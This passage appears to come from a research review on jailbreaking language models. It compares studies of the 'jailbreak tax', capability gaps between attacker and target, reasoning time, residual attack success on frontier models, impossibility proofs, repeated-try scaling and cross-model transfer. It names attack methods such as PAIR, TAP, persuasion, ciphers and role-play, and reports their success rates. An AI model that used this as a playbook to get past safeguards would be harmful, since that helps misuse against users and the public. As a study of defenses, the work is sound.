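Jailbreaks can also make a model perform worse. Souly and colleagues tested 37 of them on Dolphin, a model without safety training, using harmful requests, and on GPT-4o, using harmless exam questions. Neither model had a reason to refuse, so any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak. The jailbreaks that were best at getting past refusals tended to reduce quality the most.

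Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, named this loss and measured it precisely. Few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work, so the researchers made models treat harmless questions with known answers as forbidden. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions about mathematics or biology. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to mention things like bombs, which Claude's existing training led it to refuse. They then jailbroke the models and checked the answers:

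jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ normal accuracy.

Normal accuracy is measured on the model before it was made to refuse questions on the subject. Jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions the model answered, so an attack can have a low tax even if it rarely works.

The tax varied widely by attack and model. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9 percent of the school mathematics problems. PAIR, which uses another model to rewrite the prompt, reduced that accuracy by as much as 91 percent, leaving only about 8 percent of answers correct. Many-shot jailbreaking reduced it very little. On Claude, PAIR and TAP got an answer more than 99 percent of the time, and the tax across the attacks was at most 26 percent. The simplest way of cancelling the instruction to refuse restored full accuracy, so safety training itself didn't cause the loss.

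Nikolić and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. When jailbroken, the larger models lost about as much of their ability as the smaller ones, which counts against the idea that more capable models keep more of it.

Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic found the opposite in 2026. They used five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology, as harmless stand-ins for questions about biological weapons. The sets covered graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), virology, laboratory protocols, cloning, and knowledge relevant to biosecurity. For each jailbreak, they tried 10 ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

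The table gives accuracy on two of the sets, and the average loss is the jailbreak tax calculated over all five. All figures are percentages:

| Model | GPQA, normal | GPQA, jailbroken | Cloning, normal | Cloning, jailbroken | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6 | 39.1 | 57.6 | 39.7 | 33.1 |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2 | 51.4 | 63.6 | 44.7 | 24.3 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2 | 56.6 | 66.7 | 48.4 | 18.6 |
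| Opus 4.5 | 83.3 | 68.5 | 75.8 | 62.7 | 11.8 |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9 | 70.9 | 75.8 | 62.7 | 11.4 |
| Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 92.4 | 87.3 | 97.0 | 73.2 | 7.7 |

The more capable models started with higher accuracy and lost a smaller share of it when jailbroken. With maximum reasoning, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher on every question set than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker could therefore get more accurate answers from the newer model, even though the jailbreak reduced its accuracy.

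The cloning questions are an exception, since Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost about a quarter of its accuracy on them. The normal scores are all multiples of 1/33, so there were probably only 33 of these questions, each worth about 3 percentage points.

Differences between the attacks may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Nikolić and colleagues found the largest losses when another language model rewrote the prompt. If the rewriting distorts the question, even a very capable model can't recover the lost information. Zhu and colleagues used fixed transformations, some of them difficult ciphers, that kept all the information, so a better model could decode the question. They also compared models from different generations, whereas the Llama models belonged to one generation and differed mainly in size.

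Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models, and most of their jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. One that does, an automated search for text that misleads the classifiers, reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning by only 2 percent. But in a preliminary test on multi-step biology research tasks, nine jailbreaks lowered the score of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals by an average of 40 percent. The researchers adapted the jailbreaks to these tasks themselves, and they note that a more skilled attacker's jailbreaks might lower the score less.

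An unchanged jailbreak can become more harmful as models improve, even if it gets past refusals no more often. This is the main result for the argument from old attacks. Struppek and colleagues found that a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all its ability, which fits this pattern. The retained ability makes the vulnerability more serious but is no further evidence about DeepSeek's safety training.

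### The gap between attacker and target

The best evidence that more capable models are harder to jailbreak comes from *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had language models attack 29 target models, in more than 600 pairings, using PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and a persuasion-based method. Because safety-trained models usually refuse to help with jailbreaking, the researchers first trained the attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their refusals.

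Each attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 requests from HarmBench. The researchers compared the results with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker was more capable and less often when the target was more capable. The success rate fell especially fast once the target was more capable than the strongest attacker.

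To describe the pattern, Panfilov and colleagues convert each MMLU-Pro score *p*, written as a fraction, to a scale without limits:

logit(*p*) = ln[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)].

The capability gap is the attacker's logit minus the target's. For a typical target, the success rate *s* follows

logit(*s*) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

By this formula, an attacker that scores 62 percent on MMLU-Pro would succeed on about 51 percent of requests against a target that scores 50 percent. It would succeed on 31 percent against a target with the same score and on 9 percent against one that scores 80 percent.

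By the same formula, an old method can improve while its target stays the same. If the attacker's score rises from 62 to 80 percent, its success rate against the target that scores 80 percent rises from 9 to 31 percent. PAIR dates from 2023, but anyone can now run it with a much better attacking model. A tester who does so and reports that "a 2023 attack still works" may mainly have measured progress in the attacking model.

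In Panfilov and colleagues' tests, target ability accounted for 83 percent of the variation in vulnerability (R² = 0.83), but it accounted for less than 10 percent in the UK AI Security Institute's comparison. Panfilov and colleagues' targets ranged from a model with 1 billion parameters to OpenAI's o3, and trends are easier to detect over a wide range. The two studies also used different attacks, and the 83 percent figure leaves out four models that didn't fit the trend.

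Those four were early Llama models, three from the Llama 2 series and Llama-3-8B, and they resisted attacks much better than expected from their capability. Panfilov and colleagues suspect safety training was the reason. Llama 2 was known for refusing too much, and Llama-3-8B had apparently been trained against attacks. Later Llama models followed the general trend. A company can therefore make a weak model hard to jailbreak and then lose that advantage in its next, more capable model.

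These exceptions make it hard to credit capability alone for the general trend. Panfilov and colleagues describe a target's defensive ability as the extent of its safety tuning, but they used MMLU-Pro scores as a substitute because developers rarely disclose how much computing power they devote to safety. If companies with the most capable models also do the most safety training, the same curve would appear even if capability had no effect of its own. Howe and colleagues, whom Zaremba and colleagues quote, avoided some of this problem by studying models without explicit defense training. Among those models, larger ones were only modestly more robust on most tasks, and not reliably so.

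### More time to reason

A developer can let a reasoning model think for longer without changing its parameters. If its resistance to jailbreaks then changes, additional safety training can't be the cause, because there was none. Zaremba and colleagues used this method to study o1-preview and o1-mini.

In one experiment, 40 people tried to jailbreak o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level. The researchers then reused each prompt, unchanged, at the other four levels:

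| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Reused prompts that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Longer reasoning roughly doubled the effort people needed to jailbreak the model and halved the success of reused prompts. But almost all of that drop in success came by the third reasoning level, and nearly one in five reused prompts still worked at the highest level. Like legacy attacks, the reused prompts were fixed texts, though the testers had written them for the same model.

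The benefit of more reasoning depended on how clearly the rules settled what the model should do. When the model had a simple instruction to follow, attackers' success at making it do something else usually approached zero as reasoning increased. With harmful requests, an automated attacker that revised its prompts succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Its prompts often showed no sign of bad intent, so answering them might not have broken OpenAI's rules.

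A little reasoning can help the attacker. In one arithmetic test, the attack failed when the model reasoned very little, worked more often when it reasoned somewhat longer, and failed again when it reasoned longer still. Zaremba and colleagues think the attack failed at first because the model needed more reasoning to follow the attacker's pattern.

OpenAI was testing its own models, but others have found similar benefits. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that longer reasoning also made smaller open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, more robust. But when attackers had access to the reasoning steps, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. Longer reasoning may therefore benefit a company that hides its model's reasoning, though it would be a liability in an open-weight model.

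Reasoning also protects a model better when earlier training has prepared the model to resist attacks. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning adds more protection to models that are already robust, and that it helps most when the attack resembles the training data. Zaremba and colleagues likewise relied on the model having learned OpenAI's rules during safety training. A capable model with poor safety training may therefore reason well but be unlikely to use that ability to refuse harmful requests.

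### What capability explains about an old attack

Greater capability can explain why an old attack starts working if the earlier model couldn't follow it, as GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't follow Base64. It doesn't explain well why the jailbreak that FAR.AI copied worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That jailbreak was written in ordinary language for V3.2, which presumably understood it, so V4-Pro needed no new ability to comply. V4-Pro's greater capability only made its answers more useful to an attacker.

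If capability does help a model resist jailbreaks, we would expect V4-Pro to resist them fairly well, because CAISI judged it about as capable as GPT-5. Yet it is much easier to jailbreak than other models of similar ability. Unless outside filters explain the difference, its safety training was probably less effective than theirs. By the same reasoning, the early Llama models probably had more effective safety training than their peers.

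Capability hardly explains why a developer left a known plain-language attack unaddressed, since a test on the current model would have revealed the problem. Testing may also give some warning about a cipher that the current model can't read. Wei and colleagues labeled unclear replies separately, so they could see that GPT-3.5 Turbo had understood almost none of the Base64 requests. A developer that does the same, rather than counting every unclear reply as a successful defense, can expect trouble when its next model learns to read the cipher.

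## Why heavily trained models can still be broken

Fixed jailbreak texts rarely work on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but an automated attacker can jailbreak both, as well as the newer Fable 5.1. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, by Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, describes all three models as among the most heavily safety-trained systems ever deployed. Outsiders can't check that description. If it is right, too little safety training probably doesn't explain why some attacks still work. Some researchers argue that no amount of training could stop every attack.

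### Old texts and old methods

Franco tested 7,826 harmful requests in 10 categories, including fraud, cybersecurity and child safety, with four families of attack. TAP and PAIR are the adaptive methods from 2023. PAP, from 2024, rewrites a request once with a persuasive technique, such as an appeal to authority, and gets no feedback. The fourth family is a set of six static transformations, including Base64, ciphers and a role-play like "Do Anything Now". An open-weight Qwen model with its refusals removed acted as the attacker.

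An automated scorer flagged apparent successes, and a panel of five models from five companies then judged them. Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four of the five called the reply harmful. The judges varied in strictness, with the strictest confirming 20 percent of the flagged replies and the most lenient 66.5 percent. The panel never saw replies that the first scorer had missed, so the true rates may be higher. The table gives success rates in percent:

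| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six static transformations | 0.17 | 0.04 | Not tested |
| PAP | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| PAIR (incomplete) | 7.66 | 4.70 | Not tested |
| TAP | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| TAP and PAP combined | 5.76 | 2.72 | 8.19 |

The static attacks almost never worked in 46,956 attempts on each of two models. Comparing success rates per attempt slightly exaggerates the gap with TAP, because one TAP attempt can include many prompts, while a static attempt is a single prompt. Per request, the static attacks succeeded on at most 80 of the 7,826 requests to Opus 4.8, or about 1 percent, compared with 8.5 percent for TAP.

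Whether a 2023 attack still works on these models depends on whether the attacker reuses its text and encoding or its method. Old texts and encodings nearly always failed on the two models tested with them, but old methods, which write new prompts each time, still succeeded on a minority of requests to all three models. The successful prompts often needed little revision. About half of TAP's successes against the two Fable models came at the first of its three steps.

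Franco also read a small sample of Fable 5.1's replies to persuasive prompts that all five judges had called harmful. Roughly a fifth opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing, but then gave the requested help. A judge that looks for stock refusal phrases would have counted many of these as refusals.

### Requests that got no reply

Much of Fable 5's advantage came from not replying at all. In the TAP and PAP tests, Opus 4.8 returned some text in 91.0 percent of attempts, Fable 5.1 in 76.4 percent and Fable 5 in only 56.1 percent. An empty reply can never count as harmful, so Franco recalculated the success rates using only attempts that got a reply:

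| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, all attempts | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| TAP, answered attempts | 10.13 | 9.74 | 12.07 |
| PAP, all attempts | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| PAP, answered attempts | 3.07 | 0.69 | 9.50 |

Under TAP, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 became almost equal, and Fable 5.1 was only slightly worse. Under PAP, the differences remained. Fable 5.1 gave harmful help almost 14 times as often as Fable 5, even when both models replied.

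Franco treats the empty replies as the model declining to engage. But language models normally refuse in words, and a refusal in words doesn't count as an empty reply. Many of the empty replies may therefore have come from Anthropic's classifiers, which the company made stricter about cybersecurity for Fable 5. In Franco's tests, TAP and PAP together succeeded on 9.24 percent of cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 but only 0.28 percent of those to Fable 5. A count of empty replies in each category would help show whether the classifiers caused this difference.

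If classifiers blocked some of the prompts, the figures for answered attempts are a better, though imperfect, guide to the models' own refusals. Each model answered a different set of prompts. A classifier also probably blocks the most obviously harmful prompts, which the model might have refused anyway, so leaving those out makes the model look weaker than it is.

### A newer model that does worse

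Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three models and did worst on the matched attacks, though it improved on some requests. TAP's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2 percent on Fable 5 to 5.5 percent on Fable 5.1. But persuasion, which hardly ever worked on Fable 5, worked on 7.6 percent of all requests to Fable 5.1. On requests for help with psychological manipulation, the two attacks together succeeded 45.6 percent of the time against Fable 5.1.

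The ranking also depends somewhat on how many judges had to agree. Fable 5 did best regardless of the number, but Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 4.8 only when at least three judges had to agree.

A more serious problem is that Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the others and used a newer Qwen model to attack it, which could have raised the success rate by itself. Franco argues that this can't explain the whole decline, partly because the gap between the two Fable models under TAP is "exactly zero" once unanswered attempts are left out, but his table gives 9.74 and 12.07 percent.

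Panfilov and colleagues' formula for the gap between attacker and target gives a rough idea of how much the new attacker could matter. If the old attacker scored 62 percent on MMLU-Pro, the test they used, the new one would need to score about 65 percent to produce the difference under TAP and about 89 percent to produce the difference under persuasion. Panfilov and colleagues fitted the formula to other models and attacks, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that the new attacker could explain the TAP result much more easily than the persuasion result. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would show how much it matters, but Franco has not done that.

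If Fable 5.1 really is easier to persuade, later training may have weakened its refusals, or Anthropic may have accepted more risk to make the model less evasive. Fable 5.1 did answer many more of the prompts. Franco's results can't distinguish between these causes, but neither requires Anthropic to have done less safety training on the newer model.

OpenAI's results also show that a new model does not necessarily resist jailbreaks better than earlier ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes tests of the model without its external safeguards, using attacks that adapt over several turns. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model in July 2026, did about as well as its recent predecessors. OpenAI calls the results directional because it is still changing the test. OpenAI also says that over the same period it strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards so that they block about 10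 times as much potentially harmful activity. A user could therefore find GPT-5.6 Sol much harder to misuse than GPT-5.5 even though the model's own refusals had hardly improved.

### A proof that some prompt will work

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical argument that training can't make a model completely safe. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved (P₋) and one well behaved (P₊):

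P = *α* P₋ + (1 − *α*) P₊.

Here *α* is the weight of the model's badly behaved part before any prompt is given. Safety training makes *α* small. Each sentence gets a behavior score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good).

The theorem needs three assumptions:

- The weight *α* is greater than zero.
- The badly behaved part stays bad after every possible prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number *γ*.
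- The two parts remain distinguishable. In text typical of P₋, each new sentence is more probable under P₋ than under P₊, by an average of more than *β* on a logarithmic scale.

An attacker writes a prompt *s* that is typical of the badly behaved part. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the model now continues like P₋ are

[*α* ÷ (1 − *α*)] × [P₋(*s*) ÷ P₊(*s*)].

Each additional sentence multiplies these odds by a factor of roughly *e*^*β* or more, so a long enough prompt outweighs any starting value of *α*, however small. For any margin *ε* above zero, Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt brings the model's average score below *γ* + *ε*, and that the prompt needs no more than about

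(1 ÷ *β*) × [ln(1 ÷ *α*) + ln(1 ÷ *ε*) + ln 4]

sentences.

Suppose, as an invented example, that *β* is 2 and *ε* is 0.1. If *α* is one in a million, a prompt of nine sentences is enough. If further safety training makes the bad behavior a thousand times rarer, cutting *α* to one in a billion, the attacker needs 13 sentences, only four more.

Other defenses offer limited protection in the same framework. A safety message in the system prompt forces the attacker to write more, roughly in proportion to the length of the message. Having the model write *n* answers and picking the best-behaved one adds only ln(*n*) ÷ *β* sentences to what the attacker must write.

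Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on a Llama 2 chat model, using agreeableness and views on immigration as the behaviors. They couldn't extract the model's badly behaved part, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used its text as prompts. The chat model began to behave badly after a few sentences, about as the theory predicted. They also estimated that *β* was five times higher for the chat model than for one without alignment training. From this, they conjecture that training may make bad behavior rarer but easier to bring out with the right prompt.

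### Objections to the proof

The assumption that *α* is above zero is plausible, because a language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability. The assumption that part of the model stays bad after every prompt is much less plausible, because a model can learn to treat harmful text as a reason to stop. Llama learned this when Qi and colleagues trained it to refuse after the opening of a harmful answer. A model that did this reliably enough might have no part that stays bad after every prompt, as the theorem requires. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a model into two parts is only one way to describe it.

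Proving that a prompt exists also doesn't show that anyone can find it. The proof constructs the prompt from P₋, which an attacker doesn't have. Wolf and colleagues answer that a badly behaved copy of the model worked well enough as a substitute in their experiment. That is a reasonable answer for an open-weight model, but someone attacking Fable 5 would have to make the substitute from a different model.

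The theorem is also about the next sentence the model writes. One rude or bigoted sentence is enough to satisfy it, whereas a jailbreak for making a weapon has to produce a long and accurate answer. The theorem covers only the model, and a developer could add other safeguards, such as limiting the length of prompts, as the researchers suggest, or blocking the request with a classifier.

The most important objection for the dispute over weak safety training is that the theorem applies equally to all models with these properties. It can't explain why FAR.AI's search found a universal jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5 at a cost of about $58 but found none for Fable 5 after spending more than $14,000. Even if every model has some prompt that jailbreaks it, a developer may still have done too little to protect a particular model.

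Other impossibility arguments are weaker. *[WIP] Jailbreak Paradox* (2024) claims that no highly accurate jailbreak detector can exist for some models. According to its proof, if such a detector existed for the most powerful model that can be jailbroken, adding it would make a better model, which is meant to be a contradiction. But the better model could no longer be jailbroken, so the original would still be the most powerful model that can be. If "most powerful" instead means the best of all models, the proof depends on the assumption that the best possible model can be jailbroken, which is close to its conclusion.

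*Mission Impossible* (2024) assumes that an attacker can move the model's distribution of answers only a limited distance toward harmful ones. Under this assumption, training can prevent a jailbreak by moving the model farther from harmful answers than the attacker can move it back, but the assumption doesn't specify how far that is.

### The precedent of image recognition

Image recognition gives a reason to expect some weakness to last. Researchers have known since about 2013 that a change to a photograph too small for people to notice can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. The most durable defense has been to train the classifier on altered images with the correct labels. This helps, but it usually makes the classifier somewhat less accurate on ordinary photographs and protects less well against kinds of alteration not included in the training. Researchers have repeatedly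 broken published defenses for both image classifiers and language models by adapting their attacks to each defense.

*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) explains why good results against standard attacks can mislead. A defense is supposed to withstand every attack, so its success rate against any one attack is only an upper limit on its real strength. For example, a defense that stops 99.8 percent of static attacks but only 91 percent of TAP attacks has a strength of at most 91 percent, and a new attack may lower that limit further.

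The comparison with images is inexact. Researchers can define a small change to an image precisely, for example by limiting how much each pixel may change, and can sometimes prove that no change within that limit will fool the classifier. Nobody has an equivalent limit for rewording a request. On the other hand, an image classifier usually has to choose a label, while a language model can refuse or ask about the user's purpose. More than a decade of work on images shows how hard such a problem can be to fix, but it doesn't prove that jailbreaks will be equally hard.

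### Repeated tries

Even a model that nearly always refuses may give way to someone who keeps trying. If each try has an independent 2 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 35 tries is

1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 51 percent.

On average, an attacker would need 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 tries for the first success.

Real tries are not independent, because requests differ in difficulty. If 90 percent of requests never succeed and the other 10 percent succeed on one try in five, the average is still 2 percent per try. After 35 tries, nearly all of the vulnerable requests have succeeded, so the total is about 10 percent instead of the 51 percent expected from independent tries.

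*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) studied this with Best-of-N jailbreaking, which repeats a request with small random changes until one version works. It tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on up to 400 harmful requests. Most runs used 100 variations of each request and 300 answers to each variation, and a separate run used 10,000 variations.

Earlier researchers had described the results with a power law, in which the share of requests that still hold out falls at a steady rate as tries multiply. Biroli found that the rate changes with the number of tries. In his model, each request has its own barrier *E*, and the average chance of success per try is *e*^(−*E*). The share of requests that survive *N* tries is then approximately

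average over requests of exp(−*N* × *e*^(−*E*)).

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the barriers averaged 4.40 with a standard deviation of 1.76. An average request therefore had a 1.2 percent chance of success per try, and an attacker needed about 56 tries for an even chance of succeeding at least once. A request one standard deviation easier took about 10 tries, and one a standard deviation harder took about 330. The barriers varied much less for the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, so the simple formula for independent tries would be less misleading there.

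These numbers can't be used to rank the models by safety, because Biroli adjusted the size of the random changes for each model to get similar success rates. Most of the changes involved adding noise inside the model, which a user of a commercial chatbot can't do, though the pattern also held for random changes to the text. The mathematical model doesn't cover PAIR or other attacks that learn from failure, where a later try may have a better chance than the first.

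Biroli also doesn't treat a request that never succeeded as permanently safe, because its barrier may be too high to cross in the number of tries made. A developer that tests each request 35 times can't rule out a weakness that appears once in 1,000 tries, and an attacker with a script may well make that many.

### Jailbreaks that work on several companies' models

Some jailbreaks work unchanged on models from different developers. Fire and colleagues cite research in which simple strings of characters got past the safeguards of several leading models, and a single attack from April 2025 that worked on a wide range of models, including advanced reasoning models. A mistake peculiar to one company's safety training is therefore unlikely to fully explain why these jailbreaks work.

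The models' vulnerability may have a deeper, shared cause. Developers pretrain on much of the same web text, train their models to follow instructions in similar ways, and sometimes train one model on another's answers. Xu and colleagues say that attacks based on manipulative strategies work because language models tend to be helpful and follow instructions. They put attacks that exploit the quirks of particular models in a separate class, and criticize existing benchmarks for neglecting how well attacks transfer between models.

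But transfer would also occur if all five companies had left the same attack out of their safety data. A similar model that resists the attack text and is still useful would help tell these explanations apart. It would show that the shared cause can be overcome and that the other companies have less excuse for not overcoming it. GCG strings made on another model often succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo but almost never against GPT-4o, so at least that shared weakness was not permanent.

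Popular jailbreaks also make models look more alike than they are. People are more likely to share a text that works on several models than on just one, so the best-known texts tend to exploit weaknesses that models share. Systematic tests show more variety. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, though all four faced the same kinds of attack.

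Even models from the same company can have different weak points. In Franco's study, TAP and PAP succeeded most often against Opus 4.8 on requests about phishing and ransomware, at 26.7 percent. Against Fable 5, they succeeded most often on misinformation, at 21.7 percent. This difference is hard to explain by a cause that affects all language models equally, although Franco generated the prompts separately for each model and so didn't test whether a prompt that works on one also works on the other.

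### Raising the attacker's cost

Even if some jailbreak always exists, developers can make it harder to find. The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, but the time needed has risen from minutes to hours for some systems. In February 2026, the institute announced *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

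Its testers also broke OpenAI's next two generations of models. They found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over many steps, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. For GPT-5.6, they found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of pre-release testing, some within hours, according to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a vendor's blog post that summarizes OpenAI's system card. The post adds that OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the reported attacks.

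OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years on one chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The institute's successes are therefore better evidence that expert attackers can still find jailbreaks that a very large automated search misses than that OpenAI made little effort.

FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol is consistent with this. FAR.AI combined publicly documented techniques, while the institute's experts could invent new ones, and OpenAI had already dealt with the attacks those experts reported. Skill also made a large difference in FAR.AI's own tests. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 randomly assembled attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of 500 expert-guided attacks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 and 231. None of the 1,000 random attacks worked on GPT-5.6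 Sol, but their true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) concludes that "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." That fairly describes the gap between Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, since FAR.AI says every weakness it found belongs to a known class with existing defenses. But it doesn't follow that a developer could eliminate every weakness.

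The benefit of further safety training depends on the attacker. If an attacker blindly repeats a request, cutting the chance of success on each independent try from 2 percent to 0.2 percent lowers the chance of at least one success in 35 tries from 51 percent to about 7 percent. For an attacker who can construct the kind of prompt in Wolf and colleagues' proof, the same tenfold cut may only make the necessary prompt a sentence or two longer. Most real attackers are probably somewhere in between, so training can stop many of them but not the most skilled.

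A company that runs its own service can also limit attempts by closing accounts, and can patch a jailbreak after someone reports it. Neither is possible once people have downloaded a model. Davies says open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.
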